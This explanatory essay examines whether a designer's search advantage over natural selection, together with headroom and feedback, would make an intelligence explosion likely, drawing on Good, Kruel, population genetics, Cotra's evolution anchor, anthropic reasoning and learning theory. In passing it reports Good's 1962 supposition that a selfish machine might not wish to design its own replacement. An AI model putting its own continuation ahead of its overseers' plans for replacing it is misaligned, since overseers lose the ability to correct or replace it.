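# How large an advantage over evolution would make an intelligence explosion probable?

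## The question and the three meanings of "advantage"

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of machines, far past the human level, caused by machines designing better machines. The best-known argument for it is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

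This argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its abilities to build a more able system, which then does the same. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument in this form in *The Singularity*, describing an explosion in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. Self-improvement here includes both building a successor and altering oneself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

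Good and later writers set different thresholds for an explosion. Good used the cleverest individual person as the comparison. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, require systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole", which is much more demanding because it includes every laboratory and working scientist. The philosopher David Thorstad, who examines the idea critically, describes the claimed explosion as accelerating growth that leaves artificial agents orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the people who made them.

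Good inferred an "explosion" directly from the claim that machines "could design even better machines", and most of the later dispute is about that inference. He did not say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, every machine would be more intelligent than the last, but their intelligence would never pass a fixed limit.

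We can judge how hard the steps are by looking at evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence from nothing. Good did this in 1962. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but that a small percentage on top of that would be enough for a baby Newton. Good used evolution to measure difficulty, whereas people later began to ask how much better than evolution a designer could be.

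### Kruel's question

In November 2011, Alexander Kruel asked how great the "performance advantage" of intelligence over evolution is, and whether it is large enough to conclude that the probability of an intelligence explosion is "easily larger than 1%". His post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, collected arguments he had first written for his own blog. He published it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where many contributors took an intelligence explosion seriously.

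Kruel did not think design was useless. He listed five things that an intelligent designer can do and natural selection cannot:

- pursue a goal;
- think ahead;
- jump fitness gaps, that is, reach a good design although the intermediate designs are worse than the starting point;
- experiment directly;
- observe solutions that others have found and copy them.

He also accepted that general intelligence probably evolved in the first form that worked, and that more efficient forms may exist. But he doubted that all this was enough to meet his threshold.

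His main reason was that the list gives no sizes for the advantages. Foresight might make a designer twice as fast as natural selection or a billion times as fast, and the list would be the same in both cases. Kruel also wanted the benefit weighed against the time, energy and computation that planning and experiments require, and he suspected that each further gain in intelligence would take more of these than the last. A perfectly rational machine that found its own improvement took too many resources would have reason to stop and use the intelligence it already had to pursue its goals. He also thought that wholly new ideas come to designers by luck, much as they come to evolution, and he offered altruism and the flight of birds and insects as signs that evolution is not far behind designers.

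The 1% figure is part of an argument about priorities, particularly whether to donate to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. It was not calculated. One reader told Kruel that he really seemed to be objecting to how this risk was ranked among others, and proposed a title to reflect that. The post's title then changed. Kruel discussed the question of donations explicitly in a later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, from March 2012.

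Even for a donor, though, the value of working on a risk depends on the chance of solving it as well as the risk's probability. In a companion post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, Kruel compared a risk with a 70% chance of killing everyone and a 0.01% chance of being solved to a risk with a 10% chance of each. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.007% for the larger risk and 1% for the smaller, so the smaller one is the better target by a factor of more than a hundred. The 1% bar is best read as a rough level below which Kruel saw no reason to pay a risk special attention.

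### Three quantities under one word

"Performance advantage" can refer to three different things, and an argument that establishes one of them may say nothing about the other two.

*Search advantage* is how many times less time, computation or number of trials a designer needs than natural selection to reach the same improvement:

search advantage = (what natural selection needs) ÷ (what the designer needs)

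The result depends on what one counts. Suppose natural selection takes a million years and a trillion organisms to produce an improvement, and engineers produce it in ten years with a thousand prototypes. The engineers' advantage is a factor of a hundred thousand in time and a billion in trials. Kruel's five merits of design are all advantages of this kind.

*Headroom* is how far a designed mind could exceed the human brain, in efficiency or ability, before it meets a limit. It does not depend on how quickly anyone searches for better designs. In 1962, Good thought it "odds on" that there is no ceiling to the intelligence of machines. If there were one, he wrote, machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as information retrieval.

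*Feedback* is how much one gain in ability speeds up the next, after accounting for the rising difficulty of later gains. Greater intelligence may well make a designer better at designing, but it doesn't make an animal's mutations more beneficial, so natural selection has little feedback of this kind.

Machine tools are a convenient example because people use them to make other machine tools. In this example, a workshop's lathe cuts with a certain error, and progress means halving that error. A blind tinkerer changes parts at random, keeps the changes that help, and needs 1,000 years for each halving. An engineer does the same job with forethought. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column gives the time the engineer takes to reach the most precise lathe that physics allows.

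| Engineer's search advantage at the start | Headroom | Feedback | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 (one halving) | any | 1 year |
| 2 | about 1,000,000 (20 halvings) | none | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | none | 20 years, at a steady pace |
| 2 | about 1,000,000 | each halving takes half as long as the last | about 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | each halving takes half as long as the last | about 2 years |

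An engineer with a search advantage of 1,000 but room for only one halving finishes within a year and can go no further, however strong the feedback. If the headroom is millionfold but the search advantage is only 2, the engineer still has nearly all of it left after thousands of years. With a large search advantage and large headroom but no feedback, the engineer advances quickly but never speeds up. That would not be an explosion in Good's sense, because the better lathes don't help design the next ones.

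With strong feedback, the slow engineer takes 500 years to complete the first halving but less than one year to complete the last ten, which together are a thousandfold improvement. So a small search advantage at the start does not rule out an explosion, although it can delay one for a very long time. The example assumes feedback this strong. Whether real feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate is a separate question with its own threshold.

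Kruel came close to the same distinction in a March 2012 post, when he asked whether a chimpanzee's brain, sped up a million times, would quickly reach human-level intelligence. If it would not, he saw no reason to expect a sped-up human mind to quickly get past the human level. The chimpanzee would have a million years of thought each year, but this would help it become more intelligent only if it could turn thought into better brain designs, and speed does not guarantee that ability.

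### Orders of magnitude and FLOP

Estimates in this field differ by such large factors that people usually give them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three are a factor of a thousand and six are a factor of a million. A ratio *R* is log₁₀ *R* orders of magnitude. Multiplying ratios means adding their orders of magnitude, so a designer who needs a thousand times fewer trials than natural selection and can run each trial a million times faster has a search advantage in time of 3 + 6 = 9 orders of magnitude.

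Computation is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, that a computer performs on decimal numbers. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, takes about two billion (2 × 10⁹) FLOP. A total in FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. This unit lets us compare the computation it would take to imitate natural selection with the computation that designers use.

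Intelligence has no unit comparable to those for energy and time. It is fairly clear what it means for a machine to do the same work as a brain with a hundredth of the energy or in a hundredth of the time, but much less clear what it means for a machine to be two orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. The claim Thorstad describes makes this second kind of comparison. Headroom in efficiency is therefore easier to estimate than headroom in ability, and an estimate of efficiency headroom does not convert directly into an estimate of ability headroom.

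### "Rapid" and "probable"

Good wrote in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". More recent definitions are numerical. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a survey that defines the term as a feedback loop in which AI has automated most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, that is 25 times the normal pace. Some contributors to LessWrong in Kruel's time had hours or weeks in mind.

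A usable meaning that fits most of these is years of progress within months, where a year of progress is what human researchers used to achieve in a year without AI. An intelligence explosion also requires machines to end up far past the human level, which fast progress doesn't guarantee. Research at ten times the old pace would make five years of progress in six months. If it then fell back to the old pace, the world would be four and a half years ahead of schedule, but machines might not be far past the human level.

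"Probable" is just as loose. Kruel's bar of 1% is enough for people asking whether a danger deserves any attention. In ordinary speech, a probable event is more likely to happen than not, so the bar is 50%. Good used this stronger sense when he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century and lead to an explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) called Good's vision "quite plausible". A reader who accepts a probability of 10% could agree with Kruel's critics about the 1% bar and still reject the title of Loosemore's essay.

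Kruel's own scheme from March 2012 illustrates the gap between the two bars. He named five premises that he thought must all hold: fast self-improvement is logically possible, it is physically possible, it is economically feasible, it happens by default once general AI exists, and general AI itself is developed quickly. If each premise has the same probability given the ones before it, that probability must be about 40% for the product to reach 1%, and about 87% for it to reach 50%. The scheme is probably too strict, since AI could approach the human level slowly and then improve itself quickly, which would make the fifth premise unnecessary. Other writers of the time rejected the approach altogether and argued that any one of many different routes could lead to an explosion.

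It also matters whether a probability is conditional. Good's "unquestionably" applied to a world that already has an ultraintelligent machine, whereas his "more probable than not" included building the machine by the end of the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which refutes the forecast but doesn't affect the conditional claim. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separately defend a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI follows if human-level AI arrives. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* similarly divides a scenario by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge into the arrival of computers with human intelligence, their rapid and repeated self-improvement, and the transformation of the world.

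Comparing design with evolution bears mainly on the second of Vinge's steps. Kruel's question then becomes: given machines that can do the work of human AI researchers, what combination of search advantage, headroom and feedback would make an intelligence explosion more than 1% likely, and what combination would make it more than 50% likely?

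## How natural selection searches, and what it cost to reach the human brain

A designer's search advantage is a ratio, so estimating it requires an estimate of how much search natural selection needed. Part of that estimate is fairly reliable, because natural selection is simple enough to describe in a few equations. The total amount of search needed to produce the human brain is much less certain. Estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and there is reason to suspect that Earth's history makes the brain look easier to evolve than it was.

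### Mutation, spread and fixation

Natural selection searches by repeating one cycle. A copying error changes a gene in a single organism, which then leaves more or fewer descendants, partly because of the change. If bearers of the new version keep leaving more descendants, it becomes more common over the generations until every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation. Selection can't favor a mutation for benefits it might bring later, and a good mutation can spread only through the children of its bearers.

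Two formulas describe the cycle. Suppose that bearers of a mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many children as other members of a population of size *N*. Then:

probability of fixation ≈ 2*s*

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived the first formula in 1927. A new mutation exists in only one organism, which may die childless by accident however good its genes are. Let *p* be the probability that its line survives. The line dies out only if every child's line does, so if the number of children follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + *s*, then 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is about 2*s*. Population size does not appear in the formula because the line either dies out by chance or becomes established while the mutation is still rare.

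After that, the ratio of bearers to non-bearers rises by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation. It starts near 1 to *N* and must end near *N* to 1, and this *N*²-fold rise takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) calculates in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has about a 6% chance of fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population. In a population of 500,000, fixation takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. In a population of 100,000 it takes 768 generations, so population size makes little difference to the time.

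Population size matters more for the supply of mutations. A mutation with a 6% chance of taking hold each time it arises must arise about 17 times on average before it does. In Yudkowsky's example, a population of a million has one copying error per hundred million bases, so a particular error occurs about once in a hundred generations. The average wait for one that takes hold is then about 1,700 generations, nearly twice as long as it then takes to spread. A larger population shortens this wait because more mutations arise in each generation.

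### Serial depth and useless intermediates

Mutations that help independently of each other can spread through a population at the same time, but mutations that depend on each other have to spread one after another. Suppose that gene version B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also carry version A. While 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation (spreading to the whole population) is 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, that chance is 10%. If version C helps only organisms that carry both A and B, it has little chance of spreading until both are common.

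*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this limit serial depth. If each link takes a thousand generations, a mechanism with a hundred links in sequence takes 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years for a species with 25-year generations, like humans. Stronger selection shortens each link, but the links still have to occur in order.

After B and C have spread, a new version of A may arise that works only with them, and then losing any one part breaks the whole mechanism. Each change was still useful when it appeared, so interlocking parts are not evidence that evolution made a leap.

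Designs that do require a leap are harder for evolution to reach. In 2007 Yudkowsky counted three times that evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel. Two are the bacterial flagellum, which works like a propeller, and ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier. Both are molecular machines that assemble themselves. A wheel the size of a limb would have to grow from living tissue, and a partly formed axle is of no use to an animal. Wheels may also be rare partly because legs often do better on rough ground. But the efficiency of ATP synthase suggests that rotation itself is a good design, which selection rarely reaches because the intermediate forms give no advantage.

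A designer's search advantage over evolution depends on the kind of improvement. For a small improvement that helps by itself, the advantage may be a modest, measurable factor. If evolution could reach a design only through less fit intermediates, natural selection might need longer than the life of the planet, and the designer's advantage then has no useful upper limit.

### How much information selection can gather

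Haldane returned to the subject in 1957 to ask how many deaths it takes to replace one gene version with another. *Substitution load revisited* (2025) reconstructs his argument. Organisms without the better version die more often than they would with it, and these extra deaths are what Haldane called selective deaths. Offspring that never come into existence count as well. In a population with one copy of each gene, a complete replacement costs *N* × *D* selective deaths, where

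*D* ≈ −ln(*p*₀)

and *p*₀ is the frequency at which the new version starts. With Haldane's value of one in ten thousand, *D* is about 9, so the population must lose nine times its own number. The size of the advantage hardly matters, because a stronger mutation causes more deaths per generation over fewer generations. For species with two copies of each gene, Haldane settled on a *D* of about 30. He allowed selective deaths equal to a tenth of the population per generation, which gave one replacement every 300 generations.

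The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura converted these deaths into information in 1961. Raising a gene version's frequency from *p*₀ to 1 adds log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, so each unit of *D* corresponds to about 1.4 bits. Kimura estimated that selection added roughly 0.3 bits per generation, and about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record. The human genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Robert Worden applied a limit of this kind to brains in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) and concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information.

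These limits are probably too tight. *Substitution load revisited* argues that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, so more of them can contribute to genetic change than Haldane allowed. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, loosens the limits further. The physicist David MacKay modelled a population whose genome has *G* sites, each adding to fitness independently. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, the number of good sites varies among the children of the same parents by about √*G*, and removing the worse half of the children raises the average by a similar amount. A genome with 10⁸ such sites could therefore gain roughly 10,000 bits per generation while still far from its best state.

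*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) confirms that recombination can break the early limits. Under one of those limits, selection could maintain only about 1/μ functional sites against new mutations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. That is about 10⁸ sites at the error rate in Yudkowsky's example. The paper also proves that, in general, information can accumulate no faster than the cost of selection multiplied by the population size, which is a far looser bound than Kimura's.

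Worden's 5 kilobytes is therefore not a reliable upper limit. But MacKay's model treats genetic sites as independent, so his faster rate applies to improvements that can spread at the same time. Sex speeds up evolution much less when it requires a long chain of mutations, each dependent on the one before.

### The bill in organisms and in FLOP

The simplest way to measure the whole search is to count the organisms that took part. The computer scientist Eric Baum (2004) very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth, in order to show that evolution could not have tried every genome. A genome of three billion bases, each with four possible values, can take about 10^(1.8 billion) forms. Even 10⁴⁰ creatures could have tried only a negligible fraction of them, so the search must have relied on improving what already worked.

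Most of those creatures had no nervous system. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give figures of about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, but only 10¹⁹ insects. If insects had been that numerous for 400 million years, with one generation a year, they would total 4 × 10²⁷, which is below Baum's range. Counting every bacterium overstates the part of the search that matters for intelligence, because an engineer with electricity does not need to evolve a metabolism.

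Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counts computation in nervous systems instead. The report asks how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI system that could transform the world economy. One of its six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra's calculation has two factors:

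- Time: the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- Computation per second: about 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is Cotra's own figure, which she described as a rough best guess that she had not investigated thoroughly, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵. She gave about a 10% chance that the requirement would be near the evolution anchor and another 10% that it would be higher, so the anchor served mostly as a cautious upper end. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast would hardly have changed if she had kept only her most plausible anchor, which started from the computation of a single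 human brain.

Shulman and Bostrom had made the same kind of estimate eight years earlier, but assumed larger animals. They gave every insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, added a factor of ten for all other animals, and reached 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. They calculated that simulating a billion years of these neurons within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail, though their inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. With the simplest standard model of a neuron, which takes 1,000 FLOP per second, the whole simulation would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, thousands of times Cotra's figure. Their generous allowance for insects accounts for much of the difference, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons.

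Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that neurons evolved inside agents in a complex environment, and that simulating this environment could add many orders of magnitude. One critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Sempere's objection is sound if the anchor is meant to estimate the computation needed to rerun evolution. How much computation the environment adds depends on how realistic it must be. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and expected an artificial setting with tests of abstract reasoning to need less computation.

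Another approach is to estimate how much computation the sunlight that reaches Earth could power. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a mentorship programme, gets 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of the whole body, and proposes the lower figure as an upper bound. A rough check suggests that this bound is too low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of all the sunlight that strikes Earth would power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. To get down to 10⁴⁰, one has to assume that very little of that energy reached a nervous system, which makes the result another estimate rather than a bound.

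Ahuja and Schmidt also collected criticisms from other people, who disagreed about whether the anchor is too low or too high. Jennifer Lin argued that the anchor is too low because it leaves out the search for a suitable architecture. Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%.

As Hobbhahn's complaint shows, this number measures the computation evolution used, much of which had nothing to do with intelligence. Selection also acted on immune systems, armour and digestion, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an engineer who ran an evolutionary search without such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to choose between these figures. So 10⁴¹ is a reasonable central figure for the computation in nervous systems, with an uncertainty of several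 orders of magnitude, but it isn't an estimate of the minimum a blind search would need.

### The difficulty that observers cannot see

All of these totals come from one planet where the search succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the second, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life gets there. In both cases, observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. This is called an observation selection effect. If the second possibility is true, the totals should also include the search on all the planets where it failed.

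Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and a thought experiment shows the difference. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and ten people are created in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you look at the room number, so once you have looked, heads and tails are equally likely.

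Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if its evolution were hard, and no realistic evidence could outweigh that. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it is real. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such strong conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. People who object to them have to fall back on the self-sampling assumption, under which the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it is to evolve intelligence.

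Intelligence in our distant relatives is still evidence about how hard it is to evolve, because observers need not find it there as they must in their own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so octopuses evolved their large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from 2026, still treats such cases as evidence that the selection effect does not bias.

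In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence from these animals doesn't rule out. Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve from a worm. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. Or a common ancestor of humans and octopuses may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend, in which case both lineages benefited from it.

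Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, is more pessimistic, arguing from fossils that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence and that no species are waiting to move into an "intelligence niche". Shulman and Bostrom partly answer this by suggesting that the first species to reach this level may prevent others from following, as humans did when they drove their closest relatives to extinction. But that cannot explain why human-like intelligence did not evolve in Australia or Madagascar during the tens of millions of years before people arrived. The animal evidence therefore supports the claim that clever animals evolve easily much better than the claim that human-level ones do.

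### The five locks

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about that last stretch. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) imagined people who must open five locks by trial and error within an hour. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the three hard ones look alike. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would typically take 0.2 to 0.3 hours in the successful runs. Such a lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so if it did open in time, we can't infer how hard it was from how long it took.

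A hard step in evolution is one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left after the last step should be about as long as a typical gap between steps. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has roughly another 1.1 billion habitable years, so intelligence arrived about 80% of the way through. With *n* hard steps, the share of such planets that finish this early is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Evolution on Earth could therefore have depended on a few extremely lucky steps, but not on hundreds.

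The same reasoning limits when the luck could have occurred. In the evolutionary record, a hard step normally takes several hundred million years. Yudkowsky puts our mouse-like ancestors about fifty million years back, and the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived only about six million years ago. With seven hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that a given step took less than fifty million years is about 7%, and for six million years it is about 1%. So the selection effect distorts the record least between mouse and human, and the record of that period is a fairly reliable guide to how hard the steps were. The origin of life, of complex cells or of the first nervous systems could each have needed far more luck than the record suggests.

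The one loophole is that the model leaves out dead ends. Several kinds of nervous system could have appeared early and quickly, with only one of them able to grow into a human brain later, and the first to appear could have kept out the rest. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor design, while those where the right one came first would have a history that looked like ours. This is Shulman's third possibility again, and neither octopus intelligence nor the timing rules it out.

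Even a real hard step need not be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky points out that complex cells and multicellular bodies may each have taken evolution about a billion years, while engineers have had no comparable trouble building complicated things from complicated parts. If a hidden obstacle below mouse-level intelligence is hard for engineers too, AI researchers should meet it on the way to human-level AI. It would delay the first machines that can do AI research, but researchers would have overcome it by the time those machines existed.

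## How much faster deliberate design searches

How much faster a designer searches than natural selection depends on the problem and on what the designer knows. In the idealised cases mathematicians have worked out, the ratio ranges from a modest factor to an exponential one. Computers, AI training runs and machines such as aircraft provide real-world figures, but those comparisons also reflect differences other than the search method.

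### Programs that evolve

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010), in *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, replaced organisms with computer programs. Each program computes a whole number, and a larger number makes the program fitter. There is only one organism at a time. A mutation turns it into a new program, which takes its place if it is fitter. Chaitin asked how many mutations it takes to reach the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can compute. The answer depends on how the mutations arise:

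- Exhaustive search, which starts from scratch at every attempt, takes about 2^*N* mutations.
- A designer who chooses the mutations and applies them in the right order needs about *N*.
- Random mutation that keeps each success takes roughly *N*².

The designer and the random process use the same mutations, which change an organism's estimate of Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins eventually stops. The closer the estimate is to Ω from below, the larger the number the organism can compute. Mutation *k* adds 1/2^*k* to the estimate and fails if the result is too high. The designer applies mutations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each one settles another binary digit of Ω by halving the range in which it could lie. The random process has to wait for the same mutations to turn up in that order. The wait for mutation *k* is roughly proportional to *k*, so the total wait for *N*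 mutations is roughly proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *N*, which is about *N*²/2.

Chaitin's exact limit is *N*²(log *N*)^(1+ε), where ε can be any positive number. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) describes the same result as growth between *N*² and *N*³, which is correct but looser.

If *N* is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰¹ mutations, random evolution a million and the designer a thousand. Most of the gain over exhaustive search comes from keeping what works, which natural selection does too. This partly supports Kruel, who suspected that evolution is not far behind design. But the designer is still *N* times faster than random evolution, so its advantage grows with the size of the problem. Chaitin did not prove that this gap is real, because *N*² is only an upper limit on the time random evolution needs.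 He listed whether random evolution can be as fast as design among his open problems.

The model also makes two large idealisations. No computer can decide in general which programs run for ever, so Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the answer. He uses it to compare the fitness of programs and to discard mutations that would never finish, and he calls the second use questionable. The oracle is not essential, however. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Felipe Abrahão proved a similar result for programs with limited running time, which reach *n* bits of complexity after about *n*²(log *n*)² mutations.

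The more important idealisation is that a mutation in this model can be any program that reads the whole organism and rewrites it. Chaitin had earlier tried mutations that change a few adjacent bits, which are closer to real ones, but could prove only the exponential result. In *An Algorithmic God* (2015), Chaitin writes that he was "forced to use algorithmic mutations" to prove his theorems, and that they are very different from those of molecular biology. Each useful random mutation computes the current estimate of Ω and tries a sensible increase, which is much of what a designer would do. Evolution that changes DNA one letter at a time could therefore be much slower than *N*².

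Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, built a version that a computer can run. Grids of zeros and ones evolve towards a target grid through mutations that are either all equally likely or biased towards grids with short descriptions. They report that evolution is faster with the biased mutations, and they expected the gain to shrink for less orderly targets. But their comparison leaves out the work of calculating the mutation probabilities, which is the step that takes the most computation. Kruel's complaint was about this kind of omission, since a cleverer way of proposing changes helps only if it saves more resources than it uses.

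### What a single score cannot teach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. His typical problem is a gene that should switch on under some conditions and off under others, depending on which of *n* proteins are present. Let *f*(*x*) be the best response to condition *x*, *r*(*x*) the organism's actual response, and *D*(*x*) how often the condition occurs. Each response is +1 for on or −1 for off. The organism's performance is

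performance = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

where the sum covers all conditions. It is 1 if the organism is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. Natural selection acts only on this total, estimated from a limited number of experiences, whereas a learner can look at the individual cases that went wrong.

Valiant calls a family of functions evolvable if, from any starting point, the population and number of generations needed grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, *n*, and of the accuracy required. For example, a gene might need to switch on only when proteins 1 and 4 are both present. A mutation can add a protein to the list the gene responds to, remove one, or swap one for another. With *n* proteins, that gives about *n*² variants to test at each step, few enough for a population to try. Valiant proves that rules of this type are evolvable when all combinations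 of proteins are equally common.

He also proves that parity functions are not evolvable. For a parity function, the gene should switch on when an odd number of the proteins in some hidden group are present. A gene that tracks the right group except for one protein scores exactly 0, the same as a random guess, so selection has no partial progress to reward. With 100 proteins there are about 10³⁰ possible groups, as many as the creatures that have ever lived by the lower of Baum's estimates. A learner who sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation about the hidden group, and usually needs only slightly more than 100 cases to find it.

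Feldman and Valiant explain in *The Learning Power of Evolution* that evolution in this sense can learn exactly what a learner could find out by asking only how well a proposed rule correlates with the right one. This makes it strictly weaker than learning from general statistics about the cases. The limits also depend on how performance is scored. Feldman (2010) shows in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* that scoring by squared error makes evolution more versatile than earlier results suggested.

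A designer can face these limits too. The usual methods of training neural networks also rely on averages over many cases and also have trouble with large parity functions. A designer has the exponential advantage only if they can examine single failures and reason about their causes.

### Searching with and without a slope

Engineers train most AI systems by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much the system's error would change with a slight change in each of its adjustable numbers. Each training step changes all the numbers at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest, whereas genetic mutations occur at random.

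The mathematician Yurii Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, worked out how much a search loses without the gradient. His method picks a random direction *u*, tests a point a small distance μ away, and moves according to the difference:

new *x* = *x* − *h* × [*f*(*x* + μ*u*) − *f*(*x*)]/μ × *u*

Here *f* is the error and *h* sets the length of the step. With *n* adjustable numbers, the squared slope along a random direction is on average 1/*n* of the squared slope along the steepest direction. Nesterov proves that, for smooth bowl-shaped functions, the random-direction method needs at most about *n* times as many steps as gradient descent.

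Nesterov notes that calculating the gradient, which consists of all *n* slopes, takes at most about four times as much work as calculating the error once, however large *n* is. His random method calculates the error twice per step, so in the worst case it needs about *n*/2 times as much computation as gradient descent. For an AI model with a trillion adjustable numbers, that is 500 billion times as much.

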